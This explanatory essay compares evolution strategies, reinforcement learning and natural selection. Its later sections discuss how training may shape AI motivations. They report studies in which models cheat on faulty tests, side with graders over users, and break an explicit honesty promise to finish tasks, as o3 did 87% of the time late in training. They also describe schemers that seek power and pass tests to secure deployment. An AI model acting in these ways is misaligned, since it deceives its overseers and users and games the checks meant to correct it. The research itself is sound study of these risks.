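Evolution strategies, which add noise to a model's parameters, have an advantage on long tasks with one reward at the end, because a policy gradient has to divide the credit for that reward among many actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tested this with models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and found that evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on long Sudoku tasks and on problems that require tool use.

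The population size needed also depends on the kind of reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, the members of a small population often get identical rewards, which provide nothing to learn from, while a graded reward can work with a single pair of perturbations. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that dividing by the standard deviation makes small populations perform worse. With two copies, the normalized scores are always +1 and −1, however much the rewards differ.

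Policy gradients can handle rewards that don't vary smoothly, but they need a network whose output probabilities have a gradient. Evolution strategies can train networks without one, such as those that compute only with small whole numbers, or spiking networks (*Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, 2026), whose units either fire or stay silent. They also suit rewards that depend on several separate outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) rewards a model when its answer to a question fits its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, and argues that ordinary gradient training can't handle this. A policy gradient could treat the two outputs as one long action, so evolution strategies are mostly more convenient here.

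Limited memory is another reason to avoid backpropagation, which has to store the network's internal activity. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *DART-ES* that their version of evolution strategies adjusted every parameter using less time and memory than GRPO needed to train a small set of added parameters.

GRPO remains the better choice when the first answer has to be right, or when a model has to learn from a few hundred examples without losing other abilities. Gradients also have a large advantage when there is no pretrained model to start from. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with more than a million perturbed copies per update. The model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with the same number and width of layers that was trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, but its training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

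## Which parts of each process have no counterpart in the other?

An evolution strategy gives each copy of a network one score for everything it did. Natural selection also acts on whole lives, so a fatal mistake eliminates an animal's good habits too. Many reinforcement learners use more information than a single overall score, including what happened along the way. Evolution has features that a single network in training lacks, such as sexual recombination and the growth of an organism from an egg.

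### Credit for single steps

Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions to choose from at each, and only the action at step 7 affects the reward. The right action there earns 1 at the end of the episode (one complete attempt), and the wrong one earns 0. The policy has a separate score for each action at each step and starts by choosing at random. The learning rate is so small that the action probabilities barely change over the first few episodes.

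If REINFORCE uses only the total reward, the advantage is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. Either way, the episode raises the score of the right action at step 7 by 0.25 times the learning rate. But the learner also reinforces whatever else it did in successful episodes and weakens whatever else it did in failed ones. The scores at the other nine steps therefore move by the same amount in random directions. In units of the learning rate, the typical result after eight episodes is:

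| Basis for credit | Movement at step 7 | Movement at each other step | Combined length of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 2 towards the right action | 0.7 in a random direction | 2.1 |
| Change in expected reward at each step | 2 towards the right action | 0 | 0 |

The learner in the first row has moved slightly further in irrelevant directions than in the relevant one. Because its errors are random, they shrink relative to the useful movement, which is more than three times as large as the irrelevant movement after 100 episodes. But with 1,000 steps instead of ten, it would take about 1,000 episodes for the useful movement to match the irrelevant movement.

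The learner in the second row uses the *value* of each situation, which is the expected reward from there on. The value is 0.5 until step 7, then jumps to 1 or drops to 0. The other steps don't change the value, so they get no credit.

Selection among whole sequences of actions has a different weakness. In a small population of random sequences that copy themselves exactly, those with the wrong action at step 7 soon disappear, and chance eventually leaves only copies of one sequence, whose other nine actions are arbitrary. This does no harm until the task changes and another step starts to matter. The population then has a 50% chance of being stuck with the wrong action at that step until a mutation arises, while the learner with step-level credit still tries both actions.

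Sexual reproduction supplies a partial counterpart to step-level credit. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) showed that when all fitness differences are small, each version of a gene spreads according to its average fitness across the other genes it occurs with. Suppose each of ten genes has two versions and fixes the action at one step, and only the action at step 7 affects the total score. The right version of gene 7 then has an above-average score, while both versions of every other gene are exactly average. Selection on total scores can therefore identify the gene that matters, but only by averaging over many individuals, and it cannot credit one moment in a life separately from the rest.

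GRPO doesn't have one either, since it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this works tolerably for short answers but becomes uninformative for agents that act over many turns. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. In one software engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The survey includes 56 methods for dividing credit more finely, all published between January 2024 and July 2026.

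The most reliable way to measure an action's credit is to return to the exact situation where the agent took it, try an alternative, and compare the results. Zhang sets out conditions under which this gives an unbiased estimate. Restoring the text of a conversation may not restore the situation, because a website or a program's hidden state may have changed.

Without such restoration, a record may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent always does A when a hidden switch is on and B when it is off, and succeeds every time. Given this record, either action could be better on average, because nobody saw what the other action would have done in each case.

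Other methods use less computation by relying on indirect signs of which actions mattered. *CARL* (2025) proposes giving credit only to actions taken in the few states that decide the outcome. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the credit for each step according to how improbable the model's response was compared with the rest of the episode. This adjustment would not help at the start of training on the ten-step task, when all actions are equally likely and step 7 is therefore no more improbable than any other step.

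### Values learned from other values

To use values, a learner first has to estimate them. It could wait for the end of each episode, but *temporal-difference* learning, which Arthur Samuel's checkers program already used in 1959, adjusts each estimate towards the next one:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the present situation, $s'$ is the next situation, $r$ is any reward in between, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose that in the ten-step task every estimate starts at 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the learner can remember its choice at step 7. The first success raises the value of the situation just before the last step to 0.75. The second raises the value of the situation before that to 0.625. The third raises the value of the situation right after step 7 to about 0.56, and only then can the learner begin to credit the right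 choice at that step.

Learning from value estimates is slow at first, but later, if the learner finds a new route to a situation it already values highly, it can credit that route immediately, without waiting for the episode to end. A genome contains no running estimate of how well its bearer's life is going. A successful animal also passes on inherited responses to dangers it never met, so selection credits behaviour that never happened.

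The best attempt to connect value learning with selection is Westerdale's theorem that strings of actions and strings of genes spread by the same formula, provided that a string's value includes the payoffs before it as well as those after it. Moving the reward in the ten-step task to step 7 shows why the earlier payoffs count. The actions at step 8 then bring no further reward, so the learner has no reason to change how it chooses between them. But the actions that follow a right choice at step 7 still become more frequent overall, because the learner reaches that point more often.

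The learner never has to compute the earlier payoffs, since their effect follows from the algebra. The value of a short string is the average value of the longer strings that contain it, just as a gene's value is the average value of the genomes that carry it. Average payoff also rises at a rate proportional to the mean squared advantage of the learner's moves, which is another version of Fisher's theorem.

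The theorem shows that the two processes have the same result, but their mechanisms differ because a population stores no values. The equivalence also depends on the learning rule. Westerdale notes that it fails if the learner adds a move's value to the move's score each time it makes that move, because the update then depends on how often the learner makes the move. The same kind of flaw separates the ordinary policy gradient from the replicator equation.

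### Old experience and imagined futures

Many value-based learners store past episodes and train on them repeatedly, a technique called *experience replay*. In the ten-step task, replaying one successful episode three times would carry its value back to step 7 without any new attempts.

A gene pool also records the past, but only which variants survived, not what happened to them. Seeds that lie dormant for decades can reintroduce a lost variant without any evidence of why it disappeared. Ancestral reinforcement learning, in which new agents study a record of what their parents did, comes closer to experience replay. Organisms inherit no such record through their genes, though human children get something like it from teaching.

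Planning has even less of a counterpart in evolution. A chess program can use the rules as a model of the game, look several turns ahead, and reject a move without playing it. It can also give up its queen to win three moves later. Selection acts only on what has happened, so it can't favour a harmful mutation just because a later one might make it useful. Hamidi and Deacon, who favour an evolutionary view of learning, accept that looking ahead can be quick and efficient when the agent has an accurate model, can represent the possible solutions, and can check them with little effort. Evolution did produce animals that plan, but the planning happens in their brains, not in selection.

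In its basic form, GRPO has no learned value estimates, no replay of old experience and no look-ahead search. In these respects, the usual training of language models is closer to natural selection than the training of a chess program like AlphaZero is.

### Learning from failure alone

Selection has a counterpart to a negative advantage, since it makes bad variants rarer. But a population dies out if none of its members reproduce, whereas a policy that gets every answer wrong still exists, and penalties can move it towards answers it has not yet tried.

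In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models using only their wrong answers to a set of 7,500 mathematics problems. On the first attempt, the models did about as well as those trained with GRPO. With 256 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat its untrained version and generally outperformed models trained by other methods. Training that model only on right answers also improved its first attempts, but with more than eight attempts it did worse than the untrained version.

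The second model, Qwen3-4B, can either reason at length or answer more directly. In the direct mode, training on failures alone brought it to 94.0% on the MATH test, close to the 94.5% it already scored when reasoning at length. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge rather than introduce entirely new behaviour.

The mathematics of a penalty fits this conclusion. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 50% and two alternatives have 40% and 10%. If these were variants in a population and the wrong one died out, the other two would make up 80% and 20%, still a ratio of 4 to 1. A policy gradient step that penalises the wrong answer, with a separate score for each answer and a learning rate of 1, leaves it at 30% and the alternatives at 59% and 11%. Their ratio rises to 5.4 to 1 because the step raises the score of the more probable alternative more.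 *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) shows that stronger penalties sharpen the distribution over the remaining options, and recommends weaker ones where a model is uncertain. Penalising wrong answers therefore encourages a model to try others, but mostly those that were already likely.

### Separate lineages and recombination

A species consists of many lineages, so a harmful mutation in one leaves the others unaffected. A network in training has only one set of parameters, so an update that improves its mathematics can damage its medical advice. Engineers can save earlier versions and go back to them, but a saved version doesn't adapt in the meantime. They can also train several networks at once and copy the best, which creates real lineages. For a large language model, though, each lineage costs as much as a full training run, so there can't be many.

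Recombination lets one organism inherit beneficial gene variants from separate lineages. Suppose 10,000 genes each have a good and a bad version, fitness is the number of good ones, and every member of a population of 1,000 starts with a random set. The average member has 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. If the better half reproduces, the average rises by about 40 in one generation. Thorough mixing then creates new combinations, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again. Without recombination, the population soon consists of copies of its best original member, which has about 160 more good versions than the original average. After that, the population can improve only through new mutations.

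Reinforcement learning has a good counterpart to genetic recombination in its outputs. A policy that chooses each of its ten actions independently produces a new combination in every episode. Two useful actions discovered in different episodes can appear together in the next one, as if the population had mixed its genes completely. Language models combine tokens less freely because each token depends on the ones before it.

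In two parents of the same species, corresponding genes do roughly the same job. Parameter vectors don't match up as well, because units in the same position in two separately trained networks may do different jobs.

### A genome that builds an organism

The parameters of a network directly determine what it computes, whereas a genome has to build an organism first. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome encodes rules for how cells divide, move and connect rather than listing each connection. A single mutation can therefore lengthen all four of an animal's legs, and the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to match.

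The nearest counterpart to a genome in machine learning may be the program that defines a network and its training, a short text from which a network with billions of parameters develops. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the parameters but not this program. Engineers do modify the program between runs and keep the changes that work, so something like a genome does evolve, but outside the reinforcement learning itself.

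### Fitness that nobody assigns

No one decides how fit a bacterium is, and its fitness changes when its competitors do. A reward comes from a formula or a judge that someone chose. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to close this gap with a reward that equals the number of copies of an agent's genes in the living population. At each time step, agent $i$ receives

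$$r^i=\sum_j k(g^i,g^j)$$

where the sum covers every living agent, including $i$ itself, and $k$ is the fraction of genes that two agents share. An agent with two living relatives that each share half its genes, and no genes in common with anyone else, would get 2. When it dies, it receives a final payment for the copies expected to live after it, with later copies counting for less.

The agents lived on a grid, where they could gather food, attack each other and reproduce. In the simplest version, five families competed, and all members of a family had the same single gene. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then became good enough at finding food to reproduce, which led to more fighting within families. This continued until they learned to recognise their relatives and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger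 relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. This sacrifice resulted from the reward the agents received at death, though no one had programmed a reward for it specifically.

Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with CMA-ES. These families were smaller, and the best of them quickly died out when placed in the same world as families trained with the new reward. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which several learners adapt at once.

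This is the most direct attempt to make reward equal fitness, and it shows that complex social behaviour can come from a very simple rule. But a designer still assigned the reward, which Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge is possible only in a simulation. The genes served only as labels for measuring kinship and did not mutate or encode the agents' policies. Extinction was not final either, because the policy of a family that died out in one training episode could return in the next.

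Hamidi and Deacon, who proposed in 2025 that learning is partly Darwinian adaptation within a lifetime, take the opposite approach. They would rather make survival part of how the learner works than design a better reward. They point out that birds meet many demands at once, such as flying, seeing and hearing, though nothing ever combined these into a single score, because a bird only has to live long enough to reproduce. Different populations of activity patterns in a brain might likewise serve different goals, and patterns that use too much energy might die out.

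The proposal is useful as a source of algorithms, and Hamidi and Deacon report that adding a limit on resources to one of these algorithms produced better solutions. The proposal remains speculative as an account of the brain. One piece of supporting evidence is that people often make no progress on a problem for a long time and then solve it suddenly, much as some species change little for long periods and then change fast.

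The proposal also still relies partly on assigned fitness. In the model it draws on, by Czégel and colleagues, patterns spread according to how good their solutions are, and Czégel and colleagues speculate that the brain's reward system might provide the score. If so, the patterns still compete for a reward. Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that evolution can't explain what makes something an agent, and they look for the answer in the physics of how living things keep themselves going.

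### Evolution as an outer loop around learning

Selection shapes the brain an animal is born with, and the animal then learns from there. What it learns affects how many offspring it has, but doesn't change the genes it passes on.

In 2026, researchers simulated this arrangement with small neural networks. Each network inherited starting parameters and then practised a task using gradient training. The networks that did best after practice became parents, but their offspring inherited slightly mutated copies of their parents' starting parameters. Selection could therefore favour starting parameters that helped networks learn, without passing on what the parents had learned.

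On one task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, the evolved networks learned much faster than random ones, though they started out no better. A network with no evolutionary history needed about 1,600 passes through the data to reach the target accuracy, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. That task used supervised learning. On a reinforcement learning task, balancing a pole, networks evolved in this way did no better than untrained ones.

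Evolving the faster learning also took about 40 million passes of practice (100 networks practising for 100 passes in each of 4,000 generations) and saved fewer than 1,500. Some of the improvement may not be due to selection. The parameters started very small, and 4,000 rounds of random mutation would make them much larger, which can speed up learning by itself. A comparison with lineages that mutated without selection would show how much selection contributed.

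In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) got a more dramatic result by letting evolution change the learning rule as well. Their agents had to reach a target on a flat surface, but saw it rotated by an angle that differed from task to task. A standard reinforcement learner needed more than 3,000 trials to master one task. The evolved agents did nearly as well after five trials and reached their full performance after ten.

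By the end, the evolved agents no longer used the reward. When an agent takes a step, the change in the target's apparent position shows how the agent's view is rotated, so the agent can learn what to do without being told whether it succeeded. Evolution had built the assumption that the task works this way into the agents' learning rule, which made them fast at this kind of task but would probably make them poor at others.

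Reinforcement learning was nevertheless essential to getting there. When Arnold and colleagues removed it, so that a learning rule had to evolve, fitness stayed near zero for all 1,500 generations. With it, even the early agents could make some progress within their lifetimes, which created differences for selection to act on. However, the simulation helped evolution in an unnatural way, because about half of the mutations to the agents' connections used what the parent had learned.

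## What can evolution tell us about the motivations of trained AI systems?

Natural selection gave humans brains that learn, and it also influenced what humans want. It favoured people who passed on more copies of their genes, yet hardly anyone aims to do that. People want food, company, sex, status and children, and many use contraception. If men were trying to spread their genes, they would pay large sums to become sperm donors. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that training a system on a reward may likewise produce a system that wants something other than that reward.

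*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out the argument. It calls a system a *mesa-optimizer* if the system searches for ways to reach a goal and was itself produced by a search, such as evolution or gradient descent. A person planning a journey is a mesa-optimizer, but a plant isn't, because it follows fixed responses. The outer search responds only to performance, so it can't distinguish between two systems that have different goals but behave alike during training. Evolution selected humans for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the gene copies that people pass on themselves and the extra copies that relatives pass on thanks to their help. The paper also explains why the outer search might favour a system with some other goal. An infant that cared only about its genes would have to work out what a stubbed toe meant for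 its descendants, while an infant that dislikes pain can react at once.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique, objects that evolution has no goals but concedes that the evolution argument can be restated without them. In the restated version, evolution acts as a loss function, people do not want to minimise that loss, and so AI systems won't want to minimise theirs.

A model's goals can differ from its reward or from what its designers intended, and one mismatch can occur without the other. Suppose training scores a coding model only on tests. If the model comes to value working software, it wants what its designers intended, even though that isn't what training rewarded. If it comes to value a high score instead, its goal matches the reward, and it may cheat on the tests. The human case bears much more directly on the first mismatch than on the second, because evolution had no intentions.

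### Is evolution the right comparison?

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes two algorithms in a reinforcement learner that plays Pac-Man. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and an outer one edits the inner one to improve it. For humans, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain. But the brain also learns, so training could instead correspond to growing up. Programmers who write the learning algorithm and reward function would then take the place of evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that the animals of a single generation together perform many billions of learning steps, while selection acts on the genome far more slowly.

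The mismatch remains under the new parallel, because people don't simply want their brains' reward signals either. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect it to feel wonderful, and few parents would take a pill that made them content to lose their children. The new parallel is somewhat more encouraging, because parents and teachers control many of a child's rewards, and programmers control nearly all of a network's. But neither parallel accounts for the habits a language model has already picked up from an enormous amount of human writing when reinforcement learning starts.

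Another reply disputes the claim that humans have drifted from what evolution selected for. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, so "evolution optimised us for fitness" means little more than that the favoured traits spread. If a breeder selects moths for paleness, the higher fitness of pale moths is only a result of that choice. In humans, selection favoured a desire for sex, a wish for children and an urge to protect them, and people still have all three. Contraception made it easier to limit family size, but people had always done so, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children were a burden, had smaller families than farmers, for whom children were useful workers. On this reading, human motives have lasted well through huge changes in how people live, and an AI system trained steadily towards one set of values should keep them at least as well.

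This correction is fair, but only slightly reassuring. The taste for sugar also survived a change of environment, but it lost its benefit because it now leads people to soft drinks instead of ripe fruit. Designers care about the benefit. If human judges reward flattery, a model that keeps flattering people in every new situation has generalised robustly, but the behaviour is still bad. Training isn't always steadier than evolution either, since when a model trains on many tasks, behaviour that earns reward on one may fail on the next.

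On the most modest reading, evolution shows only that a mismatch between what a process rewards and what its products pursue is possible. Even the size of the mismatch is hard to state, because evolution has no written reward function. The history of life so far fits a process that rewards copies of DNA equally as well as one that rewards copies of anything that works like DNA. If people one day replaced their DNA with another molecule, they would fail completely by the first standard but might do very well by the second. Pope also argued, in the debate over Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), that two situations can look alike but have quite different causes. His example is an imaginary car company, "EVO-Inc", whose strange failures are not evidence about other carmakers.

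Defenders of the comparison answer that they use it to suggest possibilities, not to prove that AI systems will be misaligned. That seems right, and it makes the argument weaker than people often assume. One species can't show how often a mismatch occurs. Some of the human mismatch may not come from genetic selection, since cultural evolution accounts for a huge amount of human motivation, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out.

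A language model could come to want reward itself, even though humans didn't come to want genetic fitness. Until very recently nobody had heard of genes, so people had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could make them desire. But a language model is trained on text about reward functions and graders (the programs or models that score its outputs) before reinforcement learning begins.

### The behavioral selection model

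Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply selection to AI motivations without relying on the example of human evolution. In their model, selection acts on *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for litter whenever it sees some. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it, which one could measure by switching the pattern off and calculating how much the action probabilities change. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that cause rewarded behaviour.

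A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whatever actions are expected to lead to some result. This is only a way of describing behaviour, and it can describe any behaviour, since one can always name the action itself as the result. It is useful when a few motivations explain behaviour in many situations.

To judge how fit a motivation is, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects. It runs from the AI's actions, through test results and reward, to the influence that the motivation will have after deployment, when people put the AI to use. A motivation is fit if pursuing its aim also increases that influence. In their simplified diagram, three types of motivation can do this as well as possible:

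| Type | Aim | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or its own influence on the deployed AI | Continues to do whatever seems likely to earn reward or keep that influence |
| Schemer | A long-term goal, with deployment as a means to it | Tries to gain power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
| Kludge | Many narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model | Depends on the aims, and may closely resemble behaviour in training |

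The motivation the designers intended usually isn't the fittest. For example, if some of the tests used to grade a model's code contain errors, a model that writes only correct code will score lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. Developers can fix the tests, or tell the model during training that satisfying faulty tests is acceptable, so that following instructions no longer conflicts with earning reward.

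When a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge choose the same actions, they earn the same rewards, so reward doesn't favor any of them. If they are treated as separate variants, the replicator equation would preserve their starting ratio, while the ordinary policy gradient would increase the lead of the most common one. Their starting frequencies therefore matter a great deal. Mallen and Shlegeris call such influences "implicit priors" and compare selection to Bayesian updating, in which evidence multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis.

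This comparison is exact under the replicator equation, where a constant reward gap $g$ multiplies the odds in favor of the better-rewarded variant by $e^{gT}$ over time $T$. Suppose reward-seeking initially drives one answer in a million, the intended motivation drives the rest, and reward-seeking earns 0.1 more reward. After 50 units of time, reward-seeking still drives only about one answer in 6,700. After 200 units, it drives 485 answers for every one driven by the intended motivation. A less-rewarded motivation can therefore survive a short training run but nearly disappear in a longer one, although shared parameters would change these numbers in a real network.

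Different priors favour different motivations. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. Scheming is favoured over fitness-seeking because far more long-term goals lead to scheming than there are ways to be a fitness-seeker. Speed favours narrow habits, which require no reasoning about reward or future power. Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves, so the model organises the possibilities without giving their probabilities.

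Developers also select among models after training. In what some researchers call an *honest test*, developers credibly promise an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and so reveals its motivation, whereas an AI that wants to influence its deployment has a reason to refuse. Testing could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the more careful schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model will help little if motivations depend heavily on the order of events in training, for example if an early penalty stops an AI from ever trying a trick that would later have earned reward. According to the 2026 follow-up, a larger omission is the AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations.

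### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) models part of this picture mathematically to work out when reward-seeking should win. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on *local skill*, or task-specific know-how. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves in proportion to how often the model uses that approach. Both can eventually reach a perfect score. The more successful approach becomes more common, much as under the replicator equation.

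With only one task, reward-seeking can outcompete local skill in two ways. It may perform better from the start, as long as local skill doesn't catch up too fast. Or it may start level but improve so quickly that it soon performs better. If local skill reaches a perfect score before reward-seeking has spread, reward-seeking loses its advantage.

Training on more tasks can favor reward-seeking if it transfers between tasks better than local skills do. Suppose that practice on one task improves reward-seeking on every other task by 10% as much as on the task itself, and local skill by only 1% as much. A model that trains on 100 such tasks in parallel gets better at reward-seeking 10.9 times as fast as it would on one task alone, but at the local skills only about twice as fast. In the toy model, there is often a critical number of tasks above which reward-seeking takes over. Each tenfold drop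 in the starting probability of reward-seeking raises this number by roughly the same factor. Simulations with tasks that differed gave similar results.

These results depend on two assumptions: that reward-seeking earns more reward on average, and that it transfers at least as well as local skill. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since knowing that a grader rewards correct proofs doesn't help a model that can't write them. Arithmetic also transfers across many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training may favour general competence just as strongly. *Physics of RL* presents its equations as a source of hypotheses to test.

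### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Cheating on tests isn't enough to show that a model wants reward, because a habit of making tests pass would produce the same behavior. In the discussion of *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one commenter doubts that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would take control of its own reward signal if it could. The commenter thinks that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding situations, but that further training might make more capable models at least partly fitness-seekers.

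Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test for the difference. They measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. A capable model may disbelieve what a prompt says about the grader, or recognise a test, so the researchers changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what various parties prefer.

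For example, one copy of a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones. A second copy learns the reverse. If both copies write what they believe the grader likes, the grader matters more to the model than users do. The test needs two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and adopted it, because the model concluded that the leadership must support the law. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

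They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average as training went on, though the amount varied between evaluations. Their tendency to side with one party over another changed comparatively little for other pairs, such as users and the leadership.

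The most striking experiment forced models to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The 87% figure was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so nearly all of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made the model honest even though the same documents said its developers wanted the task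 done.

Part of the upward trend on the coding evaluations might simply come from later versions making more use of what they had read. That would make an existing preference for the grader look stronger, while a contrast between two parties that matter equally would stay at zero. This explanation works less well for the promise experiment, where both sets of documents had already pushed the early version's rate well below its starting level.

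The results count against a pure kludge as the explanation for the late version's behaviour on these tasks, because a collection of habits that never refers to a grader would not respond to new beliefs about one. But a schemer that wants the grader's approval for some further purpose would respond in the same way as a model that wants approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition. The study also covers one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and it did not test the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

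Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Cheating and caring about the grader therefore seem linked, though one doesn't prove the other.

The evolutionary argument relies on the fact that humans don't generally pursue reproductive success itself. If o3 did come to follow its grader, it differs from humans in this respect. A human who behaved the same way would start eating turnips as soon as they heard that people who eat turnips leave more descendants. Training on a reward can apparently produce something close to a desire for reward, which in this case conflicted with what the developers wanted.

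### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear, which is evidence against the idea that such training always makes a model follow its grader. It doesn't refute the result for o3, which was trained separately. A negative result also means little unless the model absorbed the invented documents and used them while working. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the planted beliefs in some environments.

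Reinforcement learning changed how Olmo models respond to tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) describes two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of this training. That version mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be under evaluation. A model can thus become more alert to tests without necessarily caring more about what the grader wants.

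The toy model suggests that more varied training tasks for o3 could explain the different results. OpenAI has not published o3's training tasks, so outsiders can't check this. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test, which is to give small language models a known advantage from reasoning about reward and train them on different numbers of tasks. This would show whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting frequency when there are more tasks.
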